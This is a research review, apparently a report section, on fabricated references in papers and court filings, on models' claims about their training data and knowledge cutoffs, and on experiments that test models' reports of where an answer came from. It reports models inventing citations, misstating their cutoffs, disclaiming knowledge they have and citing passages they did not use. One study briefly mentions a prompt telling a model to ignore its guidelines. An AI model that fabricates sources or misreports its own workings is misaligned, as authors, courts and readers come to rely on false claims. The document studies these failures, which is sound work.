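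## Fabricated references in published papers and court filings

Some of the references that models invent are published. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for them among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. This is good evidence that authors publish invented references on a large scale, but it is a poor measure of how well models cite from memory, because the number also depends on how many authors use models, whether those models can search the web, and how carefully the authors check.

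### Subtracting the ordinary errors

A real reference can be missing from every database because the work is an obscure report or because software misread its title. Zhao and colleagues therefore track the share of references that they can't match to any known work, rather than trying to decide which individual references are fake. They attribute the rise in this share since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to language models.

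They first looked up every title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. They searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a matching record or several papers citing the same title.

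The share still unmatched after all this was fairly stable until late 2022, and it serves as the baseline. Zhao and colleagues estimate the later excess with a regression, but the idea is a subtraction. If a month's papers contain $N$ references, a share $u$ of them is unmatched, and the baseline share is $b$, then

$$\text{excess} = N(u - b)$$

Suppose a preprint site received 100,000 references a month before chatbots, and 1,000 of them, or 1%, had no match. In August 2025 the site receives 200,000, and 2,600 have no match. At the 1% baseline, ordinary errors would account for 2,000 of those, so the excess is 600, or 0.3% of that month's references.

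Nobody knows which 600 of the 2,600 references are invented, so each has about a 23% chance of being one of them. Zhao and colleagues use probabilities like this to compare invented references with real ones without having to identify which are which.

The result is sensitive to the baseline. If ordinary errors on the imaginary site had risen from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because authors were citing more works that databases don't cover, the excess would drop from 600 to 400. But there is good evidence that language models caused most of the real rise. It appeared in all four collections, which cover different fields and store their references in different formats. Among arXiv's subfields, those whose abstracts showed more signs of machine-assisted writing also had more excess references, with a correlation of 0.44.

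### The rates in August 2025

Three of the collections hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for a journal's review. PubMed Central holds journal articles.

| Collection | References examined | Excess rate, August 2025 | Excess references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
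| SSRN (social science, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The SSRN rate is by far the highest, but it seems to rest on little data. If 767 references are 1.91% of the month's total, that total was only about 40,000.

The PubMed Central count is an extrapolation. The researchers examined a random tenth of the archive's recent papers, and 0.27% of one month's references in that sample would be only about 800, so they must have scaled the number up to the whole archive. Scaling up from a random sample is reasonable, but almost two-thirds of the August total of 12,738 comes from it.

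Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in the whole of 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. About a third of these fall between September and December. The researchers consider the estimate conservative because they did not count a reference as fabricated just for a misspelled title or for wrong authors or dates.

### Many papers with a few invented references

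Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references were spread over many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. They conclude that authors mostly accept a few bad suggestions among many good ones.

This holds less well for SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2 points. If those papers had reference lists of ordinary length, they would account for about half of SSRN's excess. Another audit also found some concentration. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026), a reprinted Columbia University press release, describes a check of 500,000 science and engineering papers by a team under Maxim Topaz, who also led the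 closed-book test of 26 models. The team found 1,135 fabricated references in 619 papers, and more than a third of those references were in just 27 of the papers.

### Invented papers with prominent authors

When a model invents a paper's title, it often invents the author names too. In the arXiv data, names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than names in real references to match any existing researcher. The researchers they did match had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references.

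A 2025 conference paper cites a nonexistent article called "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback". The reference lists Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, all established researchers in language technology, as authors and gives a volume and page range in a real journal. Its link opens an unrelated paper about a text encoder.

The real references that models recall show a similar bias towards well-known works, and repetition in the training text could explain both. The matching may slightly exaggerate the effect. Zhao and colleagues linked a name to a researcher only if the citing paper was close in subject to that researcher's work, and someone with hundreds of papers has covered more subjects.

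The researchers also found that the valid references in papers with hallucinated references favoured prominent authors more than those in similar papers without them. They read this as a sign that models suggested many of the valid references too, but call the evidence only suggestive. Inexperienced authors may cite prominent people more often even without a model's help.

### What moderators and reviewers catch

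arXiv's moderators reject some submissions before they appear. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the rate of hallucinated references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate among accepted ones. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they were presumably reacting to other faults in the same papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references still got through.

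Journals also left most hallucinated references in place. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Some unmatched references are real but obscure works, which an editor has no reason to remove, so the share of invented references that survived could be somewhat lower. Rates were markedly lower in the most prestigious tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least prestigious tenth, with no consistent trend in between.

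### Audits that check references one by one

In an audit for *The Lancet*, Topaz's team flagged individual references as fabricated across 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the audit found at least one fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026.

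The team found a similar trend to Zhao and colleagues, but a far lower rate of fabrication. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, it flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references. The figures imply that about 0.008% of references in 2025 were fabricated, roughly a thirtieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August.

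Much of the gap probably comes from what the *Lancet* audit left out. As Practical Neurology notes, it skipped references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no such identifier, so the audit could catch a reference to one only if it carried another paper's identifier. The team also estimated how many of its flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed, so its count is best treated as a minimum. The excess method catches more, but it also counts references that were harder to match after 2022 for other reasons.

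Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own publisher and had no close title match in a database. The researchers then checked these by hand, stopping at the first nonexistent work in each paper. They found nonexistent works cited in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.7% at the last conference of 2025.

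Sakai and colleagues warn against treating these references as proof that an author used a language model. Authors also copy references from Google Scholar and reference-management software, which may already contain invented entries.

The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses the company's data, reports 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five reviewers had read each of these papers. GPTZero sells a tool for checking references, as The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out, so it had an interest in finding many fabrications. Its rate is still lower than the one Sakai and colleagues found at the language conferences that year.

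### Court filings

Lawyers and people who represent themselves in court have also cited fabricated cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material as of November 2026. The figure comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. With some exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.

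The true number of such filings must be much higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) lists three reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, courts don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Nobody has a count of all citations in court filings, so we can't calculate the share that are fabricated and compare it with the share in scientific papers.

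Charlotin's court database also records whether cited cases support what a filing says about them, which the large audits of papers do not. It separates invented cases from false quotations and from real cases that a filing misrepresents. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to read the cited case, but few readers of a scientific paper have such a motive to read its references.

### From a printed reference back to the model

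The share of invented references in print is roughly the product of three quantities:

$$r = m \times f \times s$$

Here $m$ is the share of references that authors take from models, $f$ is the share of those that are invented, and $s$ is the share of the invented ones that authors fail to catch. Suppose authors take 1% of their references from a model that invents half of them, and miss 80% of the invented ones. Then $r$ is 0.4%, close to the arXiv rate. But $r$ is also 0.4% if authors take 20% of their references from a model that invents only 4%, and miss half of the invented ones. The field data are therefore consistent with either a bad model that few people use or a fairly good one that many people use.

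For the same reason, a rising rate doesn't mean that models are getting worse. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers who wrote affected papers had published much less before 2023 than those who wrote comparable papers (62% less on arXiv). If models bring in more authors who don't know the literature well enough to spot a fake reference, $m$ and $s$ both rise, even though $f$ may be falling.

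The steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that new AI search and research assistants, which collect citations from the web, may have caused it. If so, much of the increase came from systems that were not working from memory alone.

A search tool doesn't guarantee that a reference came from the search. Rao and colleagues found that every dead link cited by four of OpenAI's search-enabled models was missing from the web archive, which suggests that the links had never worked. A real search engine should occasionally return a page that has since disappeared, so these models may have been generating some addresses from their weights. Rao and colleagues could not confirm this without access to the systems, and it is even harder to tell from a printed reference how a model produced it.

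Zhao and colleagues also look only for missing titles, so their method can't detect misattributions. They believe misattributions are more common than invented titles, but nobody has a reliable way to count them at this scale.

Invented references may also become harder to detect as they accumulate. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that appear only in other papers' reference lists and have no traceable publication. Their matching rule would accept some of these as real because several papers cite the same title. Developers train models on many of the same open-access papers, so a model trained on an invented title often enough could learn to recall it as reliably as a real one. It would then pass tests that detect fabrication by asking a model the same question several times.

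## What models say about the contents of their training data

People also ask models about their training data as a whole, such as whether it included a certain book or website, when it ends, or how much of it was computer code. Most developers keep the data private, so these answers are harder to check than a single reference. The model can't check them either, because it has no list of its training documents.

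A model's output can provide evidence about its training data through explicit claims or through behaviour. Suppose a user asks whether the training data included *Salt and Paraffin*, the invented lighthouse memoir. "Yes, I was trained on it" is an explicit claim. If the model can continue a passage from the memoir word for word, that behaviour reveals exposure to the text. The two can conflict, since a model might deny being trained on a book that it can recite, or claim to have been trained on one that it knows only from reviews.

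### Testing for exposure with prompts

Researchers developed the main prompting tests for exposure in 2023 and 2024. Golchin and Surdeanu designed one for benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. They give the model the benchmark's name and the beginning of one item, then ask for the rest. A second prompt gives the same beginning without the name. If naming the benchmark brings the model's continuation closer to the original, the model has probably seen the item along with its label.

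DE-COP tests whether a model was trained on a book by giving it a multiple-choice quiz. The model sees four versions of a passage, one copied from the book and three paraphrased, and has to pick the original. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the original may be easy to spot if the paraphrases are clumsy, so books published after the model's training provide a fairer baseline. If a model picked the original for 60% of passages from a memoir and 35% from new books, the 25-point difference would be the evidence that it had seen the memoir in training.

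Neither test shows which document the model read, since a review or another website may quote the same passage. Models can even complete some passages after training on data from which researchers removed every exact copy. Failing a completion test is also weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. OLMo 3 could rarely continue its own training documents word for word, so a user who relied on this test would wrongly conclude that nearly all of them were absent. A quiz is less demanding, because recognising a passage is easier than reciting it.

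### When the data ends

Researchers have most closely studied explicit claims about the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Developers often publish a cutoff, but a single date can be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished this reported cutoff from a resource's effective cutoff, the date of the version that best matches what the model learned.

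To estimate it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version, averaged the results for each month after removing outliers, and rescaled them:

$$r_m = \frac{p_m - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

Here $p_m$ is the average perplexity for month $m$, and $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest monthly averages. The effective cutoff is the month where $r_m$ is 0, because the model predicts that month's wording best.

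For three models trained on the Pile, the minimum was around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's minimum was in mid-2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason in the training data because it is open. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. These old versions came from web crawls, which keep collecting old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates had missed many of them.

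This method needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't release. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Another model graded the answers, and an algorithm looked for dates where the scores dropped sharply. The researchers also asked each model for its cutoff. Some of the results:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Last sharp drop |
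|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Not published | October 2023 | July 2024 |
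| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | Not published | July 2024 | July 2024 |

Developers had published a date for 23 of the 35 models. Six of those models gave the same date, and the other 17 gave an earlier one. Some were off by only about a month, but GPT-OSS-120B was off by almost three years.

The measured dates have problems too. Many models decline to answer questions about recent events, which lowers their scores even if they have the knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues also found earlier, smaller drops in many models and suggest that these mark separate phases of training. But more than a dozen models from nine developers all had a drop in February 2023, which suggests that the questions, or the web's coverage of the events, changed then.

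The date at which a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated US financial facts, such as inflation rates and share prices. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, more than two years before its last drop on news questions. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimated cutoffs from models' recall of past economic outcomes, and these were up to eight months earlier than the developers' cutoff dates. It reported no cutoff for three small models because they kept guessing outcomes, even for months after their training.

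### Knowledge that a model disclaims

Qian and colleagues also compared a model's claims of knowledge with its ability to answer, one fact at a time. They collected 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026. In one version of each question, the model chose among three or four possible values. In another, every value appeared twice, once with a statement like "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing.

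To measure knowledge, they left out the numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They kept all the interest-rate decisions but gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would score only one third on them. On the resulting 1,340 facts, GPT-5 scored 76%, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Some of its right answers must have been lucky. If it knew a share $k$ of the facts and guessed the rest with the 27% accuracy expected by chance, then

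$$k + 0.27(1-k) = 0.76$$

which gives $k \approx 0.67$. Luck therefore explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, for example, then picked the right figure, $55.51.

The denials were a poor guide to what the training data contained. Of the facts GPT-5 claimed not to know, it got 75% right when they came from before its measured cutoff and 33% right when they came later. A denial may be less wrong than it looks, though, because picking a price from a list takes less knowledge than producing one unaided.

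Other models claimed to know more than they did. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts and got 36% to 37% right. Llama 3.3 kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-4o's claims were more informative, since it got 83% right when it claimed knowledge and 34% when it didn't.

### Where the claims come from

Most of a model's pretraining text was written before the model existed, so the text can't describe that model's training unless the developer adds a description. A model's explicit claims about its training data must usually come from another source.

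Some of what models say about their training data may come from text about earlier models. Five of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested gave September 2021 as their cutoff, although one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also answered 2023. The date was right for only one of the five, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Articles and saved conversations spread that date across the web, so the other models may have learned it as the usual answer when asked for a cutoff.

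The same process could explain why models made by other companies sometimes call themselves ChatGPT. The wrong name suggests that their training data included ChatGPT output, but it doesn't show whether the developer collected it on purpose or picked it up in a web crawl.

A second source is the example dialogues that developers use in post-training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced phrases of this kind through the public training data of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The study concerns claims about consciousness, but it shows how a developer can install a standard self-description. These are the counts per billion tokens:

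| Phrase | The Pile (pretraining) | Dolma (pretraining) | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

OLMo 2's response to the first phrase barely changed over four trillion tokens of pretraining, although Šekrst had expected the model to learn the phrase from the chatbot conversations in Dolma. Given the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", the model assigned "feelings" a probability of 0.1% at the end of pretraining and 25% after training on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues. A developer could teach a model to repeat a cutoff date or a list of datasets in the same way.

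Third, a claim can come from the system prompt, the text that a developer or operator places before the user's question. If the prompt includes the line "Your knowledge ends in August 2024", the model can repeat the date without having learned anything about its training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that system prompts can also give a model information from after its cutoff. The four Llama models tested by Pęzik and colleagues all gave the exact date Meta publishes, although their scores on news questions dropped three to nine months before that date. Example dialogues or a system prompt could produce that pattern, but a model relying on its own knowledge would probably have given an earlier date.

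Finally, a model might infer its cutoff from what it knows, for example by recalling the latest election it has information about. DeepSeek R1 may have done this. It gave July 2024, the month its scores dropped, and DeepSeek had published no date for it to repeat. But unpublished training dialogues could have contained the date, and one match in a table of 35 models could be luck. Such an inference would also be unreliable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly, and the answers did not clearly indicate 2023, the approximate year of the models' cutoff. A model that happened to recall an outdated fact would place its cutoff too early.

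### When a claim counts as evidence

Šekrst sets two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet before it counts as evidence of what it reports. The reference condition requires that the "I" in the statement refer to the model that produced it. The causation condition requires that the reported state helped cause the statement. A recording of someone saying "it's raining" fails the causation condition because it would sound the same in any weather.

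The released OLMo 2 model's claims about consciousness did not meet this standard. It answered no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked plainly whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, the model referred to itself as an AI in 5% of continuations, down from 34%. The largest model in the study has 1.4 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for today's commercial systems.

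Šekrst does not apply the conditions to claims about training data, but they fit well. If a model gives September 2021 as its cutoff because ChatGPT used to, the date describes a different model, and the answer would be the same whatever the model's own data contained. A model that infers its cutoff from what it knows does better on causation, because newer training data could change the answer. A claim learned from developer-written dialogues is secondhand, and it is as reliable as the developer's records, provided someone updates the dialogues for each new model.

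It is also much easier to test what causes a model's claims about its training data than what causes its claims about consciousness. A developer could train two models that differ only in whether their data included the memoir *Salt and Paraffin*, then ask both about it. If both claimed to have read it, the claim would not be evidence that a model had.

Šekrst also requires that a claim stay the same when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Qian and colleagues' results suggest that models' claims to know something often don't. They told models to assume it was the last day of the month before the one in question and to answer as they would have then. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

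A model's claim may be correct yet contain nothing specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this for behaviour. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations. When given only a description of the situation, the models made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates.

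Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave a higher correlation of 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were mostly describing how AI assistants behave in general. Asking about "you" made the answers more flattering but not more accurate. The largest commercial models were not clearly better at describing themselves.

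An answer that lists Wikipedia, web pages and code as training data would usually be right for any language model, so it doesn't show that a model has information about its own data. To test for that, researchers would have to ask about sources that only some models were trained on, then check whether the model's answers are more accurate than a description of a typical model's data. Nobody seems to have published such a test, even for OLMo, whose full training data is available.

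Fine-tuning can somewhat improve a model's knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, which improved their predictions of the behaviour in those records. It didn't help much with other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. This change would be less of a problem for reports about training data, because fine-tuning can't alter which documents were used in pretraining. But the model would still be repeating a list that the developer could publish.

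### Records to check the claims against

Open training collections offer the best check on what a model says about its training data. With the Pile, Dolma or OLMo's full training data, anyone can search for a passage or count how often a phrase appears. Even then, it can be unclear whether a source counts as included. The developers of Falcon's RefinedWeb collection left out every page from wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues found many copies of Wikipedia articles in it that came from other websites. A model trained on RefinedWeb could therefore be right that it learned from the text of Wikipedia articles but wrong that the text came from wikipedia.org.

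For closed models, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to *Re-Search* (2026), some of the data for DeepSeek's V4 Flash was collected no later than about May 2025, per the company's public summary, while Jia's method puts the model's effective cutoff at July 2025. The summary's date covers only some of the data, so the two dates don't necessarily conflict, but this also makes it hard to use the summary to check a claim about when the data ends.

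*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses stricter criteria. To meet them, a developer must give each language's share of the data to two significant figures and break the content down into categories more specific than "internet data". Readers could use such figures to check a model's claim about its data mixture, but they would need access to the data or a full list of sources to determine whether the data included a particular memoir.

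Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, offer a partial check on the training mixture even when developers don't disclose it. Many developers build them by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what the sample contained. If sequences typical of code merged early, the sample probably contained a lot of code. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses the merges to estimate the shares of languages, subject areas or sources. The estimate applies to the tokenizer's sample, though, and the developer may have trained the model on a different mixture.

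## Intervention tests of models' reports about where an answer came from

Users can also ask a model where a single answer came from. Researchers test these source reports by changing what the model used, or a record of what it used, and checking whether the report changes. The experiments so far concern reports of whether an answer came from the model's input, such as a document or a user's suggestion, or from its memory. None tests whether a model can tell one training document from another. They are still useful here because they directly test Šekrst's causation condition, under which a source report is evidence only if the way the model answered helped produce the report.

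### What a model stores while it answers

The most detailed experiment, in *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), uses the key-value cache, the intermediate results a language model stores as it processes text.

A model processes each token through a series of layers. At each layer it computes two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value, and the software keeps them so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's query (another list of numbers) with the stored keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. It then takes a weighted sum of the stored values:

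$$\text{output} = \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t \propto \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the later token's query, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value of earlier token $t$, and $n$ is the length of the key. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1.

A token's key and value depend on the text before it as well as on the token itself. If a model reads "What is the capital of France?" after a sentence about Paris, the cache holds different numbers for the question than it would after a sentence about snow. The cache could therefore contain a trace of how the model reached its answer, even though the question and answer are the same in both cases.

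### Changing the document, then changing the trace

Afendulev and colleagues started with 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. They tested two OLMo models and two Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document and answered a question. The researchers told it to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. They then asked the model to choose the source of its answer, either "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (its memory).

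| Document | Example | Expected answer | Expected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| False fact | The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| Irrelevant fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Neutral sentence | Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

A model could produce its report by reading the document again and checking whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers let the model answer "Tokyo" and then, before asking about the source, deleted the document's entries from the cache or replaced them with those of an irrelevant fact. They left the entries for the question and answer unchanged. No report changed in any of the four models. The models could quote the replacement document, so they had access to it, but they still answered "context". Reports also didn't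 change when a model answered from memory and the researchers then inserted a sentence that stated the right answer.

The researchers then did the reverse, using two runs in which the model answered "Paris", one with the true fact and one with the snow sentence. They copied the question and answer entries from one run's cache into the other's. The receiving run kept its own document, and every word of the conversation stayed the same. This time every report changed to match the run the entries came from, in all four models and in both directions. When the copied entries came from a run with the same kind of document, no reports changed.

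The second result rules out another simple explanation, that the model bases its report on whether it could have known the answer. The answer was "Paris" before and after the swap, but the report changed.

The pattern held on longer Wikipedia passages, with a few exceptions. When the researchers deleted or replaced a false passage, 98.4% to 100% of reports stayed the same, and when they swapped the question and answer entries, 97.2% to 100% changed to match.

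### Pushing the report in a chosen direction

Afendulev and colleagues next looked for the part of the cache that drives the report, using the two smaller models. For each layer, they averaged the values stored after a true fact and subtracted the average stored after an irrelevant one. The result, $d$, is a direction that separates the two situations. They then changed the stored values of the question and answer after the model had answered:

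$$v' = v \pm \alpha d$$

Adding $d$ should make the model more likely to report "context", and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and at $\alpha = 1$ the change is as large as the average natural difference. The researchers computed the directions from some kinds of facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as painters and inventors. This table gives the share of reports that changed:

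| Document | Model | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | OLMo | 42.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Irrelevant fact | Qwen | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral sentence | OLMo | 12.8% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Neutral sentence | Qwen | 0% | 2.4% | 100% |
| False fact | OLMo | 0% | 60.5% | 100% |
| False fact | Qwen | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| True fact | OLMo | 0% | 46.6% | 98.9% |
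| True fact | Qwen | 0% | 96.6% | 100% |

Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. In the two conditions the researchers checked, the models could still repeat their answers and quote the document after the intervention, so it had not simply impaired them generally.

At its natural size, however, the change often had no effect, and a change two or three times larger could work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. A further test mostly answers this concern. The researchers changed only the component of each key and value that lies along the fitted direction, giving it the size it had in the other run. This flipped 97.9% of OLMo's reports and 100% of Qwen's without amplifying the change. When they instead swapped all the question and answer entries but restored this one component, only 1.1% and 0% flipped. The component therefore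 accounts for nearly all of the effect, at least for pairs of true and irrelevant facts.

### Does the trace record use, or only availability?

These percentages don't measure how often source reports are right, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the unedited model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of runs qualified, but only 81% to 82% did when the smaller OLMo model read an irrelevant fact, mainly because it declined to answer. An experiment on causes needs this filter, since it has to start from a known report to detect a change, but the filter also removes the cases in which the model misreported its source.

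The researchers themselves raise the deeper problem that the trace may record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. Availability and use always go together in their main experiment, because the model is supposed to use a relevant document and can't use an irrelevant one.

The researchers had already checked that the model could name the capital of France after reading only a neutral sentence. When it then reads the true statement "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris", it might have taken the answer from the document, from memory, or from both. The expected report is "context" in every such case, but nobody has independent evidence that the answer came from the document.

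To separate using the document from merely having it available, the researchers computed a second direction from runs with the same false document but different instructions. One instruction told the model to follow the document, and the other warned that it might be wrong. Applied to the answer's values alone, this direction removed 72.1% of "context" reports after a false fact in OLMo and 100% in Qwen, but it almost never created a "context" report in Qwen. The answers also differed between the two instructions, so the direction may partly reflect the difference between answers such as "Tokyo" and "Paris". The researchers conclude that this direction doesn't settle whether the reports reflect use or availability.

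The best evidence that the trace is related to whether the model used the document comes from applying the original direction while the model was still answering. When the researchers told the model to follow the document but pushed it towards memory, 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's switched from "Tokyo" to "Paris". When they told it to answer from memory but pushed it towards the document, 85% and 73% switched to the document's answer. Random directions rarely switched answers, except for OLMo in the second test, where they switched 24%. The same direction thus affects both the choice of source and the later report, but it might only signal that a relevant document is present, which could also make a model more likely to use it.

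### Predicting the source from a model's internal state

An observer can also try to infer an answer's source from the model's internal state, without asking the model. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether an answer came from context or memory.

The researchers needed training examples in which the model had only one possible source for the answer. They picked a name from each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then asked the model three differently worded questions to see whether it could produce the name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that memory was the only source. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the passage was the only source. In both cases, the model had to complete a sentence with the name.

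On held-out examples from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe had macro-F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes, so 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68. The wording therefore provides some clues, since generic descriptions are more common for well-known things, but the model's internal state adds a lot of information.

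This design has the same weakness as the source-report experiment. In the training examples, the passage contained the answer whenever the passage was the source and never when memory was the source. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting whether the answer is in the passage.

To test the probe, Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random passages. The probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that there was a passage. When the random passage also contained the answer's words in an unrelated setting, accuracy fell to 0.72, which suggests that the probe relies partly on whether those words are present. When both the passage and the model's memory contained the answer, the probe chose the passage 87.1% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the models prefer context, but the probe could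 equally be detecting available evidence, because nobody knows the true source in those cases.

A better test uses passages that contradict the model's memory, since the answer then shows which source the model used. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on these passages. An earlier probe trained on such conflicts scored lower, at 0.64 to 0.76, but both results are well below the main reported score of 0.96.

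### Citations on answers that came from memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Cited but Unused* that models in a retrieval system don't mainly cite the documents they use, although the internal signals might suggest that they do. The models read five retrieved passages and answered factual questions from ASQA, citing the passages.

In this method, a program finds a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It replaces the value with a false one everywhere in the passages, and the model answers the question again. If the new answer contains the false value, the model must have taken it from the passages. If it contains the original value, the model must have recalled it, because the original is no longer in the input.

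In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began. A Qwen model wrote the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of those, share with a citation | Claims from the passages, share with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
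| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
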